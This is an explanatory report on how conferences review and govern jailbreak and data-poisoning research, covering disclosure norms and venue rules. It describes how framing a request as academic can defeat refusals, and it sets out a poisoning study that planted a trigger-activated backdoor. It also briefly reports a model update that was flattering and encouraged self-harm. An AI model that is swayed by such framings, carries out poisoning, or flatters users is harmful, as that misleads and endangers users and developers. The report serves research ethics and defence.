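# How conference peer review handles jailbreak and data poisoning research

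## Jailbreaks, data poisoning and how a conference reviews a paper

Jailbreaks and data poisoning are two ways to attack an AI model. A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to provide help that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Data poisoning means placing chosen material in a model's training data so that the model later misbehaves. Researchers at universities and companies study both and usually submit their findings to machine learning or computer security conferences. In peer review, a handful of other researchers read each paper and advise the conference on whether to publish it.

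An attack paper's main contribution is a way to make a system fail. Such papers are dual-use research, meaning that developers can use the results to repair systems while others can use them to cause harm. The term "dual use" traditionally distinguished civilian from military applications. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) point out in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* that this distinction leaves out criminal use by civilians, which is possible now that language technology is so widely available.

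### The two attacks, and what a defender can do about them

Suppose a publisher sets up a chatbot to discuss its detective novels but never reveal the murderer. One reader asks for the name and is refused, while another says the question is preparation for a university seminar on plot construction and gets the name. The second reader has used a jailbreak, a wording that the model's refusal training did not cover, and has not changed the model itself. Real jailbreaks can be about as simple. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports that requests set in an academic, simulated or operational context succeeded in tests on commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Other jailbreaks are found by automatic search and look like nothing a person would write.

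The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a standard vocabulary for these attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It defines a jailbreak a little more narrowly, as an attack that the model's own user carries out through prompts. It uses a separate term, fine-tuning circumvention, for training a model further until it stops refusing, which requires a way to alter the model and not just prompt it.

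Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. Attackers often use it to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that assigns whatever label the attacker wants when a small white square appears in the picture. Poisoning can also cause harm without a trigger, for instance by changing a model's answers on a few chosen cases.

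Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute to plant a harmless backdoor of this kind. The researchers added a small number of documents to ordinary training text, and in these documents random words followed an arbitrary phrase. Models trained on the mixture wrote normally until the phrase appeared in a prompt, then produced gibberish. The team trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents each. A hundred documents did not reliably plant the backdoor in any model, but 250 did at every size. In the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

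Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. A fixed number of documents is much easier to supply, because developers train on public web pages and anyone can write one. However, gibberish is easy to teach, and Anthropic leaves open whether so few documents would be enough for larger models or for harder behaviours such as bypassing safety training.

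A defender's options against a jailbreak depend on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can retrain it, put a filter in front of it or withdraw it for every user. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues give an example in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm. That fault was not a jailbreak, but a developer can respond to a jailbreak in the same way. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, because it released the model with open weights. Anyone can download the parameters, and OpenAI cannot recall or patch those copies. Casper and colleagues count over three million downloads of the model a month. A developer can ship safety filters with an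 open-weight model, but anyone running a copy can switch them off.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may be able to study an open-weight model at leisure and find weaknesses that a similar closed model shares. A paper that attacks only open-weight models can therefore still matter to a company that has never released one.

Poisoning may already have damaged a finished model by the time anyone reads about the attack. Casper and colleagues note that developers find it hard to remove what a model has absorbed, and that they may discover a failure in data filtering only at the end of a long training run, when they may have to start again from scratch. The discussion is mainly about harmful knowledge rather than planted backdoors, but the difficulty looks much the same. Anthropic sees an advantage for the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the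 poisoned text first and the developer can inspect the data and the resulting model afterwards. This helps protect the next model, but is less useful for one that people have already downloaded.

### What an attack paper contains

Researchers can release or withhold at least five parts of an attack paper separately, though arguments over whether to publish tend to treat the paper as a single thing. The least detailed part is the finding that a flaw exists, for example that a certain kind of request defeats a certain kind of model, and how often. The method explains how the attack works, and the code automates it. The fourth part is the working prompts, or the poisoned data in a poisoning paper, which a reader can use without understanding the attack. The fifth is the harmful outputs the model produced once its refusals failed, which may be dangerous to release even long after the flaw is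 repaired. Researchers use the word "artifact" for the code, data, prompts or models that accompany a paper.

Authors already divide papers along these lines. *ADVERSA* names the general framings that worked but omits the exact prompts, on the grounds that precise wording would help attackers more than research; other researchers can ask the author for the full artifacts. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) has two tiers. The public tier contains a description of the protocol, cleaned-up prompts and the scoring rules. The restricted tier contains full transcripts and the record of which provider's model did what, and it goes only to the affected providers and, in confidence, to the venues reviewing the work. The author can also supply a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that lets an auditor check that everyone received the same unaltered files. Defence papers face the same problem,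 because testing a defence means attacking the system it protects. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which proposes a defence against jailbreaks, includes the model's replies in its released files, with harmful details blacked out where necessary.

Leaving the prompts out of a paper achieves little if the released code searches for prompts automatically, because anyone who runs it will get new ones. But withholding the code slows defenders, who must then rebuild an attack before they can test against it, and a malicious reader may benefit from the delay. Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language models and found that 36 per cent came without usable code.

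### From upload to decision

Conferences have more say over these choices than journals do. In computer science, the conference paper is usually the final, full-length, permanently archived publication, and researchers build careers on it, whereas in many other sciences a conference talk previews a journal article that carries more weight. Conferences also have fixed deadlines, which suits a field where results can become outdated within months.

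NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the largest in machine learning, and its procedure is fairly typical. Authors upload their papers to the website OpenReview by a single deadline. Papers carry no names because review is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. Authors upload code and data separately. Under the main track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), reviewers must keep this material confidential but do not have to read it, so a working attack can pass through review in a file that no reviewer has opened.

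Reviewers bid for the papers they would like to read, and the organisers use the bids to assign papers after excluding people with close ties to the authors. NeurIPS lists only ties to authors, so a reviewer could be assigned a paper about their own employer's product. Lent and colleagues retell such a case from earlier work by Kohno and others, in which a reviewer employed by a software company receives an anonymous paper that reveals a severe flaw in that company's product. The reviewer must choose between telling the employer, which would protect users, and keeping quiet, which would respect the authors' rights in peer review. The NeurIPS confidentiality rule favours keeping quiet. Lent and colleagues observe that the dilemma might never arise if the authors had planned to warn the company themselves.

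Each reviewer writes an assessment and scores the paper. An area chair, who handles a batch of papers, checks the quality of the reviews and writes a first summary of what could still change the outcome. The authors reply in writing but cannot revise the paper yet, so if they promise to remove a set of prompts, readers will see the change only in the final version. The reviewers and area chair then confer without the authors. The area chair reaches an initial decision with a senior area chair, who oversees about ten area chairs and tries to keep their standards consistent. The program chairs, who run the process, settle the harder cases and finalise the list of accepted papers.

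A reviewer can flag a paper for ethics on the review form, and the area chair is supposed to make sure that questionable papers are flagged. The flag triggers an ethics review, in which separate reviewers judge the paper's risks and conduct, not its technical merit. Their comments go to the original reviewers, the area chair and the authors, who may respond. NeurIPS (2026) describes the role as advisory in its call for ethics reviewers. They suggest ways to reduce harm, and only the program committee accepts or rejects papers. In extreme cases the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality, but NeurIPS calls such rejections rare. Some security conferences have a standing research ethics committee for the same purpose. Under either arrangement, a paper that nobody flags will usually not get an ethics review.

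Researchers are usually allowed to publish a paper before it is reviewed by posting a preprint, a version they put online themselves, often with their names on it. NeurIPS allows this so that researchers can establish the date of their work and share it promptly, and it tells reviewers not to look for the preprint. Material may therefore have been public for weeks by the time an ethics reviewer suggests removing it. Lent and colleagues note that a substantial number of papers in their field appear as preprints, especially those on attack methods, and that some of these never go through peer review.

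### Telling the developer and telling the public

AI researchers have borrowed terms from computer security, a field that has long dealt with when to disclose flaws. Public disclosure means making a flaw known to everyone, and Lent and colleagues include both open-access conference papers and preprints. Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public, usually with an agreed waiting period. The embargo is the period between the private notice and publication.

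The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. Its *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes the usual disclosure process. The finder informs the vendor and proposes a publication date. The two sides negotiate, sometimes through a third party, and publish together on the agreed date. They typically publish the finding without the proof of concept, a working demonstration of the attack, to slow down anyone who wants to copy it. If they cannot agree on a date, the finder may publish everything. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists other ways embargoes fail, including vendors who stop answering and attackers who are already using the flaw.

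For years the best-known disclosure timetable was Project Zero's. Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor had 90 days to issue a patch, and the team published the details 30 days after the patch came out. If the vendor had not issued a patch by day 90 and had none coming within a short grace period, the team published the details without waiting for one.

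AI has disrupted that timetable. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that attackers can now use language models to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days mostly create a false sense of secrecy. Several people are also more likely to find the same bug independently. Project Zero will therefore cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028, as reported by Arghire (2026) in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in 2027. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, also gives rediscovery as the reason. These policies concern ordinary software bugs, and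 nobody has shown that jailbreaks should have the same deadlines. Conference review is also slow by comparison. The ethics review periods at NeurIPS ran from 6 July to 13 August 2026, so a 30-day embargo starting on 6 July would have expired before they ended.

A harder problem is knowing whom to tell. Software has a vendor, and a vendor that hosts its own product can often fix it quickly for most customers. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a weakness that could not be handled this way because it affected all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way of fitting such models. The algorithm's inventors had deployed nothing, and no one could list all the products that used it. A jailbreak that works on many companies' models raises a similar problem, as does poisoned text on the open web, which any number of developers may have collected.

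Researchers differ on whether to notify the companies whose models they attack. *Unvalidated Trust* contacted the affected providers about each failure. *ADVERSA* contacted none, reasoning that the framings it used were already well known and not specific to any product. Lent and colleagues found no statement in the 80 papers they examined that anyone had carried out coordinated disclosure. This is partly because many of the papers attacked older models or ones the researchers had trained themselves, and some researchers may have contacted a company without saying so. But papers on newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, also left it unclear whether anyone had told the developer.

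## What machine learning conferences require of attack papers

Besides NeurIPS, researchers submit attack papers to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which cover language models. Each has ethics rules that apply to all papers. Of the five, only the ACL makes authors wait a fixed time between telling a developer about a new attack and publishing it. USENIX Security, a conference for security researchers, is stricter than the ACL.

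### From impact statements to ethics review

In a 2018 article, *It's Time to Do Something*, Hecht and colleagues proposed changing peer review to reduce the harm that computing does. TMLR quotes them in its ethics guidelines as saying that researchers can no longer simply assume that their work will be good for the world.

In 2020, NeurIPS introduced the broader impact statement, in which authors discuss what their work could mean for society. *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature* (2021) reports that two ACL conferences, NAACL 2021 and ACL 2021, also recommended such statements, and points out that a well-meaning researcher may not know enough about ethics or law to judge the risks of a technology.

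The ACL conferences were already recruiting people to help with ethics review. According to Bender (2024), who co-chaired the NAACL 2021 ethics committee, that committee had two chairs and 39 members, up from two chairs and six members at EMNLP 2020, another ACL conference. ACL-IJCNLP 2021's *Ethics FAQ* (2021) warned that the conference could reject papers whose authors had "inadequately addressed legitimate ethical concerns". ACL Rolling Review, the ACL conferences' shared review system, still uses those words.

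Much of the wording in today's conference rules dates from 2021. Seven researchers, including Samy Bengio, Kate Crawford and Iason Gabriel, prepared ethics guidelines for NeurIPS, which TMLR later adapted. ICML also adapted its rules from NeurIPS. In December 2021, the ACL introduced a responsible research checklist based largely on the one NeurIPS used that year, as ACL Rolling Review announced in *Arr Changes December* (2021). ICLR has its own code, which it last reviewed in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

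### What authors must write

NeurIPS no longer requires a separate impact statement. Authors complete a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and social impact, which forms part of the paper. They should still consider possible harms and may discuss them wherever they like, but NeurIPS gives no extra pages for this, so a passage on misuse in the main text leaves less space for results. ICLR and the ACL do not count such passages towards the page limit.

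ICLR requires less. Every author must acknowledge its code of ethics on submission, but the ethics statement is optional and limited to one page. In its guidelines for the 2027 conference, ICLR (2026) suggests including one in papers that raise ethical questions, including those with "potentially harmful insights, methodologies and applications". Most attack papers fit that description, but their authors decide whether a statement is needed.

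ICML's *Research Ethics* requires authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, applications or data, and to explain their decisions. It strongly encourages them to propose ways of reducing those risks. They need not deal comprehensively with some risks, particularly those from "general-purpose methods being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways". This exemption is reasonable for someone who invents a faster way to train models and cannot foresee every use. It should not cover jailbreak papers, because the purpose of a jailbreak is to get a model to give forbidden help. The exemption is harder to apply to an efficient method of searching for text that produces a chosen output, because the method has many uses and inventors who had not tried jailbreaking with it might call that use speculative.

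TMLR expects authors to discuss potential harms and how to reduce them, without "excessive speculation". It expects them to accompany a new adversarial attack (an input designed to make a model fail) with defences or other mitigations, because the attack "might give unbalanced power to malicious entities". It does not explain what authors should do if they know of no defence. TMLR adapted its guidelines from those of NeurIPS, but the current NeurIPS code has no comparable sentence about attacks.

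The ACL's conferences require a limitations section and reject papers before review if they lack one. An ethics section is optional, but authors must complete the Responsible NLP checklist. One of its questions is whether the authors discussed the potential risks of their work, and the guidance lists adversarial attacks as an example. ACL Rolling Review suggests several remedies, including "providing defenses in addition to attacks" and controlling who can obtain a model. Authors may answer "no" if they justify it, and reviewers cannot reject a paper just for that answer, but a misleading answer can lead to rejection without review. Since EMNLP 2025, the ACL's conferences have published the completed checklist with each accepted paper, so readers can also check the answers (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025).

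The ACL also restricts the harmful text that a paper may reproduce. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) allows such text only if it is legal in the United States, relevant to the research and useful to the explanation. A warning must precede the text so that readers can avoid it. The policy's examples of harmful text are hate speech, misinformation, depictions of crime and violence, and accounts of trauma. The warning protects readers from distress, but it would not stop anyone from copying dangerous instructions that a jailbroken model had produced.

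Authors must reconcile these requirements with rules on openness. NeurIPS expects every paper to include enough information to reproduce its results, though authors may provide a description instead of code. Its Evaluations and Datasets track, which handles benchmarks and similar resources, has stricter rules. If the main contribution is reusable software, NeurIPS (2026) requires the authors to release the code on submission. Reviewers must also be able to open any new dataset without asking the lead researcher for permission. Someone who submitted a collection of working jailbreak prompts as a benchmark would therefore have to share it with every reviewer, although NeurIPS permits controlled access in rare cases for ethical reasons.

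At ICLR, code that authors upload with a paper becomes public along with it. To keep their code private, authors can instead send reviewers and area chairs a private link during the discussion period. At ACL conferences, authors who say their code will be available must release it by the time of publication, so they cannot promise an attack's code and then withhold it.

### Telling the developer before publication

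The NeurIPS code of ethics covers disclosure in one sentence. Authors who reveal a flaw in somebody's product "should follow the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". (Responsible disclosure is an older name for coordinated disclosure.) Models with a "high risk for misuse or dual-use should be released with necessary safeguards", and NeurIPS gives the example of making users accept a code of conduct before they get access. Under a separate security clause, researchers whose work could open vulnerabilities "should take concrete steps to recommend or implement" protections.

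The safeguards clause would apply to a poisoning paper whose authors want to share a backdoored model, or to a jailbreak paper that comes with a model trained to stop refusing. The clause does not mention prompts or attack code, which a jailbreak paper is more likely to include.

The disclosure clause works best when one company owns the system and has a procedure for reporting flaws. If the owner has no procedure, authors have nothing to follow. NeurIPS sets no minimum notice period and does not ask authors to show that they contacted anyone. An owner could also forbid publication until a fix is ready, which might never happen for some jailbreaks, and the code has no guidance for that case.

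ICML left out the disclosure sentence when it adapted the NeurIPS code. It refers readers to that code for a fuller discussion, but doesn't make clear whether the sentence applies to ICML authors. ICLR gives researchers a general duty to tell the appropriate parties, including anyone who may deploy a system, about its capabilities, limitations and "potential problems". This could mean warning a developer about a jailbreak, but the wording seems better suited to people who build a system and hand it over than to outsiders who break one. TMLR's ethics guidelines don't mention telling developers.

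The ACL's rule, in force since 25 April 2025, is far more specific. Authors who describe a new way of making a model behave in an unintended and potentially harmful way must first try to contact its developers. Cahill and colleagues set a minimum of 30 days between that notice and first publication anywhere, including as a preprint. The 30 days may overlap with peer review. Authors must also record whom they contacted, how and when, and the dates of any replies. A paper that describes a new weakness but lacks this record may breach the policy.

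The extension to preprints matters because the ACL otherwise lets authors post a paper under their own names at any time, even during review. Authors only have to try to contact the developer and allow reasonable time for a fix, so a developer cannot block publication by not replying or not fixing the problem.

The rule covers only specific adversarial techniques that nobody has published before. A researcher who notices a model giving dangerous advice in response to an ordinary question need not notify anyone. *ADVERSA*, which tested well-known framings, would probably be exempt too. Poisoning seems to be covered, since it also makes models misbehave. But the policy does not specify whom researchers should contact if they poison only their own model, using a technique that could work on anyone else's.

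The policy does not specify where the record of contact should appear, but IJCNLP-AACL SRW 2025's *Author Guidelines* (2025), written for a student research workshop, tell authors to put it in the paper's section on ethical considerations. Unlike the ACL policy, they name jailbreaks explicitly and require authors to contact developers before submission. If other venues did the same, readers could see who had warned a developer, which Lent and colleagues could not tell from the papers they examined.

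The ACL relies on complaints to deal with breaches of its publication policy. Under the procedure set out in *Process for ACL Publication Ethics Review* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024), complaints go to the association's publication ethics committee, whose chairs decide whether to investigate. The accused author has two weeks to respond, and at least three committee members then judge the case. The ACL's executive committee votes on any sanctions, which include compulsory revision, removal of the paper from the ACL's archive, and a ban on submitting work for one to five years. These penalties may deter authors, but they cannot undo an early disclosure, because the ACL cannot remove preprints from other archives.

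### Which papers reviewers flag

A flag at NeurIPS can concern any potential violation of the code of ethics. For an attack paper, the obvious grounds are the clauses on security and disclosure. Another clause prohibits circulating research that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". Read literally, it could cover any jailbreak that gets a model to help with a crime, but it appears under the heading of human rights, and NeurIPS probably does not intend it for research that tests safeguards.

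The Evaluations and Datasets track has a more precise test for flagging a paper. The work must appear to raise an issue under the code, and the reviewer must feel unable to judge its severity or suggest a remedy. In one example close to jailbreak research, a dataset for testing safety guardrails on child safety seems to lack proper access controls, and the reviewer does not know the field well enough to help. A reviewer who did know the field should tell the authors what to change instead of flagging the paper. NeurIPS therefore uses the flag to call in expertise that a reviewer lacks. An expert on jailbreaks could deal with a serious problem without raising a flag, so the number of flags would be a poor measure of how many papers raise ethical problems.

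ICML has six categories for flagging:

- discrimination, bias and fairness concerns
- inappropriate potential applications and impact
- responsible research practice
- privacy and security
- legal compliance
- research integrity issues

None of the ethics review categories names attack methods. "Privacy and Security" seems the natural place for a jailbreak or a backdoor, but its only example is that authors who use identifying information should make reasonable efforts to ensure that nobody can identify individuals from the results. A reviewer could also use "inappropriate potential applications", where the example is weapons, or "legal compliance", which includes terms of use that an attack on a commercial model might break. However, nothing in the categories would remind a reviewer to flag an attack paper. Integrity issues, such as plagiarism or hidden prompts aimed at AI reviewers, go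 straight to the program chairs instead of ethics review.

ICLR encourages reviewers to raise possible violations of its code. Anyone with an OpenReview account can also comment during its public discussion, though outsiders must give their names. An employee of the company whose model the authors attacked could therefore object openly, or write only to the area chairs or program chairs. TMLR's guidelines have no separate flag, and its reviewers assess "Broader Impact Concerns" as part of the ordinary review.

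At the ACL's conferences, reviewers and area chairs can flag a paper for ethics review but must justify the flag. In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) complain that a "huge majority" of flags have no justification, or only an entry such as "N/A". They warn that too many flags burden the ethics reviewers and may delay valuable research. A missing ethics section does not justify a flag by itself, and neither does the possibility that someone could misuse a dataset on a sensitive topic.

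An ethics reviewer then looks for a "substantial ethical issue", which ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* define as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of language research. This standard could let most attack papers through. Jailbreak papers are now common, so a new one that resembles earlier ones may add little risk beyond the field's norms, even if it would help an attacker. The definition is better suited to catching unusual papers, such as one that releases far more dangerous outputs than earlier work did.

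The ACL's guidance is also inconsistent about future misuse. Under the same guidelines, ethics reviewers should treat it as an ethical issue if authors fail to consider harmful applications or to discuss ways to reduce the harm. But the ACL Ethics Committee tells conference organisers that ethics chairs should review how researchers carried out the work, not "future uses beyond what authors discuss". Future use is the main concern with a jailbreak tested safely in a laboratory, so an ethics chair who followed the committee's advice strictly would have little to examine if the authors had not discussed misuse.

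### Who reads a flagged paper and who decides

In 2026, NeurIPS asked each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers. The reviewers' advice does not bind the program committee, which alone decides and may reject work that has "grossly violated" the code. NeurIPS reports that after past rejections of this kind, authors received substantial guidance and were invited to revise and resubmit. It does not publicly label papers as flagged, and if a paper is accepted, its authors may choose whether to publish the ethics review.

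Ethics can also affect the decision less formally, through reviewers' scores. NeurIPS reviewers score papers from 1 to 6, and the scoring guide reserves the top two scores for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations. It also lists such considerations among the possible reasons for a 1. An ordinary reviewer who thinks that authors have ignored the risks of an attack can therefore lower the paper's score without calling in an ethics reviewer. Rejection on ethical grounds alone requires a gross violation, but a much smaller concern may be enough to get a borderline paper rejected.

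The ACL adds a stage in which ethics chairs check whether a flagged paper needs a full ethics review. The *Ethics Chair Handbook* for ACL's 2025 conference set a 48-hour target for this check. If the paper needs a full review, the ethics chairs assign two ethics reviewers where possible and send the recommendations to the program chairs and area chairs. The program chairs decide which papers to accept. Li and Ducel, in *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*, stress that having an ethics committee should not discourage ordinary reviewers and area chairs from rejecting papers over ethical concerns. In at least one case, according to the ACL Ethics Committee's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*, an area chair rejected a paper for ethical reasons, and the ethics chairs declined to intervene because they did not want ethics review to be the only route to such a rejection.

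ICML sends flagged papers to ethics review, except in integrity cases, but its research ethics page does not specify who makes the final decision. ICLR's author guidelines mention no separate ethics panel, so the reviewers and area chairs deal with concerns themselves. ICLR reserves the right to reject work "at any point" if the work violates its code. TMLR uses reviewers' concerns mainly to help authors improve their papers, and rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases, when they violate key ethical principles.

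Rejecting an attack paper as too dangerous to publish does not necessarily keep it from the public. NeurIPS publishes a rejected paper only if the authors opt in. ICLR's policy is to release all submissions after it announces its decisions, including rejected and withdrawn ones, and authors cannot delete them. For the 2027 conference, the submission deadline was 16 September 2026, public discussion opened on 29 October, and decisions are due on 9 December. Authors who warned a developer on the day of the deadline gave it about six weeks before public discussion began.

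### The rules side by side

| Venue | What authors must write | Who can raise a concern | Who reads a flagged paper | Who decides | Telling the developer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Checklist; no separate impact section | Reviewers and area chairs | Ethics reviewers, who advise | Program committee; rejection on ethical grounds alone only for gross violations | Authors should follow the system owner's procedure; no minimum notice |
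| ICML | Discussion of risks directly tied to the work; exemption for speculative uses of general-purpose methods | Flags during review, in six categories | Ethics review; program chairs for integrity issues | Program chairs for integrity issues; ethics page silent on other cases | No rule of its own; points to the NeurIPS code |
| ICLR | Acknowledgement of the code; ethics statement optional | Reviewers; named members of the public can comment | Ordinary reviewers and area chairs | ICLR, which can reject at any point | General duty to tell "appropriate parties" about problems; no procedure or notice period |
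| TMLR | Discussion of harms and mitigations where applicable; defences expected with a new attack | Reviewers | Ordinary reviewers | TMLR, which rejects on ethical grounds only in rare cases | No rule in its ethics guidelines |
| ACL conferences | Limitations section and checklist; ethics section optional | Reviewers and area chairs, with a justification | Ethics chairs, then ethics reviewers if needed | Program chairs of each conference | Attempted contact at least 30 days before first publication, preprints included; may overlap with review; authors must keep a record |

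## What security conferences require of attack papers

Security researchers were publishing attacks on software long before anyone jailbroke a chatbot. The field's four leading conferences are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) and the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS). All four were slow to write ethics rules, and they adopted their strictest measures after a scandal over how two researchers had run an experiment.

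### From the Menlo Report to the call for papers

Network researchers began the debate in 2009 by arguing about botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers controlled by a criminal. Studying a botnet closely may require infiltrating it without the consent of the computers' owners. The argument led to the Menlo Report of 2012, which sets out ethical principles for research on information and communication technology. It adapts the Belmont Report of 1979, which set out principles for medical and behavioural research in the United States.

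The Menlo Report has four principles. Respect for persons covers informed consent and the protection of vulnerable people. Beneficence means weighing probable harm against probable benefit and keeping the harm small. Justice means distributing risks and benefits fairly. The fourth principle is respect for law and the public interest.

Security conferences were slow to adopt the Menlo Report. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues read 99 calls for papers, the documents that tell authors what to submit and how, from USENIX Security, NDSS, IEEE S&P and CCS. USENIX Security was the first to mention research ethics, in a single sentence in 2013. NDSS followed in 2015, and IEEE S&P and CCS in 2017. None cited the Menlo Report until IEEE S&P did in 2022, ten years after its publication. The US Department of Homeland Security has since archived the report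 without replacing it (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, 2025), but USENIX Security still recommends it to authors as a starting point.

Early program committees could manage without written rules because they were small enough to meet in one room and discuss every submission, so anyone uneasy about a paper could say so before the vote. The conferences have since grown too large for this, and submissions have more than doubled since 2020. The field's best-known failure of ethics review happened at a conference whose committee no longer discussed every paper.

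### The hypocrite commits case

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, and its developers maintain it in public. Anyone can email a proposed change, called a patch. A maintainer reviews it and, if it is good, adds it to the code as a commit. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to find out whether an attacker could use this process to slip in a vulnerability.

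Wu and Lu looked for places where one more condition would make the code dangerous. A patch that fixed a real but minor bug nearby could supply that condition, and a maintainer would see only a helpful change of a few lines. They called such patches "hypocrite commits". They also studied 138 earlier patches by other people that had introduced bugs, to learn why reviewers had missed the bugs.

Wu and Lu then tried the idea on the real kernel, sending patches to its developers under false identities in August 2020, according to a timeline by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board that Machek (2021) quotes on the kernel mailing list. *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)* (Wu and Lu, 2020) describes three flawed patches, each changing fewer than five lines. When a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they pointed out the flaw, asked the maintainer not to apply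 the patch and supplied a correct one. They reported that no flawed patch had reached any version of Linux. They later explained in the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) that they had not asked permission because maintainers who knew about the study would have been on the lookout.

IEEE S&P accepted the paper for its 2021 conference. According to the program committee's statement (IEEE S&P, 2021), two of the four reviewers voted to accept and two gave a weak accept, which put the paper in the top 5 per cent of submissions. One committee member briefly raised a possible ethical concern in a review, but nobody followed it up. The committee did not discuss the paper at its online meeting because the reviewers agreed on acceptance.

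After the researchers posted the abstract on Twitter in November 2020, Linderud, Torres-Arias and two other signatories wrote to the chairs, in *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, and asked them to reconsider. They saw no sign that the researchers had consulted an institutional review board (IRB), the body that approves research on people at US universities. Members of the kernel's core team had told the signatories that they knew nothing of the study and could not easily assess its effects. The signatories also warned that automated systems, which copy patches into other versions of the kernel, might copy a flawed patch without the later one that corrects it.

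The chairs told the authors to take the question to their university's IRB, which decided that the study was not human-subjects research. IEEE S&P kept the paper. In December, Wu and Lu apologised for wasting the maintainers' time but defended the experiment as safe.

In April 2021, patches from an unrelated project by the same group revived the dispute. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, banned the whole university from contributing. "Our community does not appreciate being experimented on," he wrote, as Tom's Hardware reported. The university's computer science department suspended the research on 21 April. Five days later, Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper, writing to the chairs that they should have sought the community's agreement first and did not want others to take the study as a model.

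The kernel developers still had to decide whether to trust the university's other contributions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, the Technical Advisory Board re-reviewed 435 commits with help from more than 80 developers. It found 349 correct and 39 in need of fixing. Most of the others had already been fixed or no longer mattered. The maintainers therefore spent far more time checking honest contributions than dealing with the three flawed patches. The board recommended that the university find an experienced developer to vet its future patches. The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* now allow experiments on developers only with their explicit agreement.

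### What the reviewers missed

After the ban, the whole IEEE S&P program committee investigated the paper, in more than 170 recorded exchanges. It concluded that the researchers had breached the Menlo Report's principles on consent and beneficence by deceiving the maintainers without debriefing them afterwards and by risking adding bugs to critical software. Members disagreed about whether the maintainers were formally human subjects, but agreed that this did not settle the matter, because the Menlo Report also covers "secondary stakeholders", people whom a study affects without studying them directly. The committee believed that an experiment on a simulated software project would have been at least as informative and much less risky.

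The committee also criticised its own chairs for offering these authors the chance to get an IRB's decision after running their experiment. Authors should get that decision beforehand, and the chairs now called the offer a mistake. The IRB's decision was less reassuring than it had seemed, because the application had not described the experiment in enough detail. An IRB may also know nothing about some questions that matter in security research, such as how to disclose a vulnerability.

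The reviewers also missed a scientific problem. The authors had sent five patches from two anonymous accounts. One was unrelated and sent by accident, and another turned out to be valid, so the maintainers accepted it. They rejected the three flawed ones, but not necessarily because of the hidden bugs. The experiment therefore gave little support to the claim that patches with hidden bugs get past review, and the paper described it ambiguously and in places misleadingly. The reviewers could have discovered this by examining the patches, but reviewers usually judge a paper's claims and do not have to inspect the code.

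Nobody on the committee argued that publishing the idea would help attackers. The reviewers had noted from the start that people already knew a malicious contributor could add a vulnerability on purpose. The case is therefore a weak precedent for a jailbreak that researchers tested through their own accounts, where the concern is how readers will use it. It is much more relevant to some poisoning research. For example, planting poisoned text on public web pages to see whether an AI company collects it would also be an experiment on people who had not agreed to take part, and the effects might be impossible to undo.

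### Research ethics committees

IEEE S&P promised a standing ethics committee from 2022, with members trained in human-subjects research and related fields. Authors would tick a box if their work involved human subjects, and reviewers would have a box for any ethical concern. Jailbreak researchers could truthfully leave their box blank, so a reviewer would have to notice any problem. IEEE S&P modelled the process partly on the ethics review that ICLR had recently introduced.

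USENIX Security set up a research ethics committee in 2022, at first by asking 15 experienced program committee members to look at papers that reviewers had flagged. NDSS now has one too. CCS leaves ethical questions to its track chairs, who each oversee one research area.

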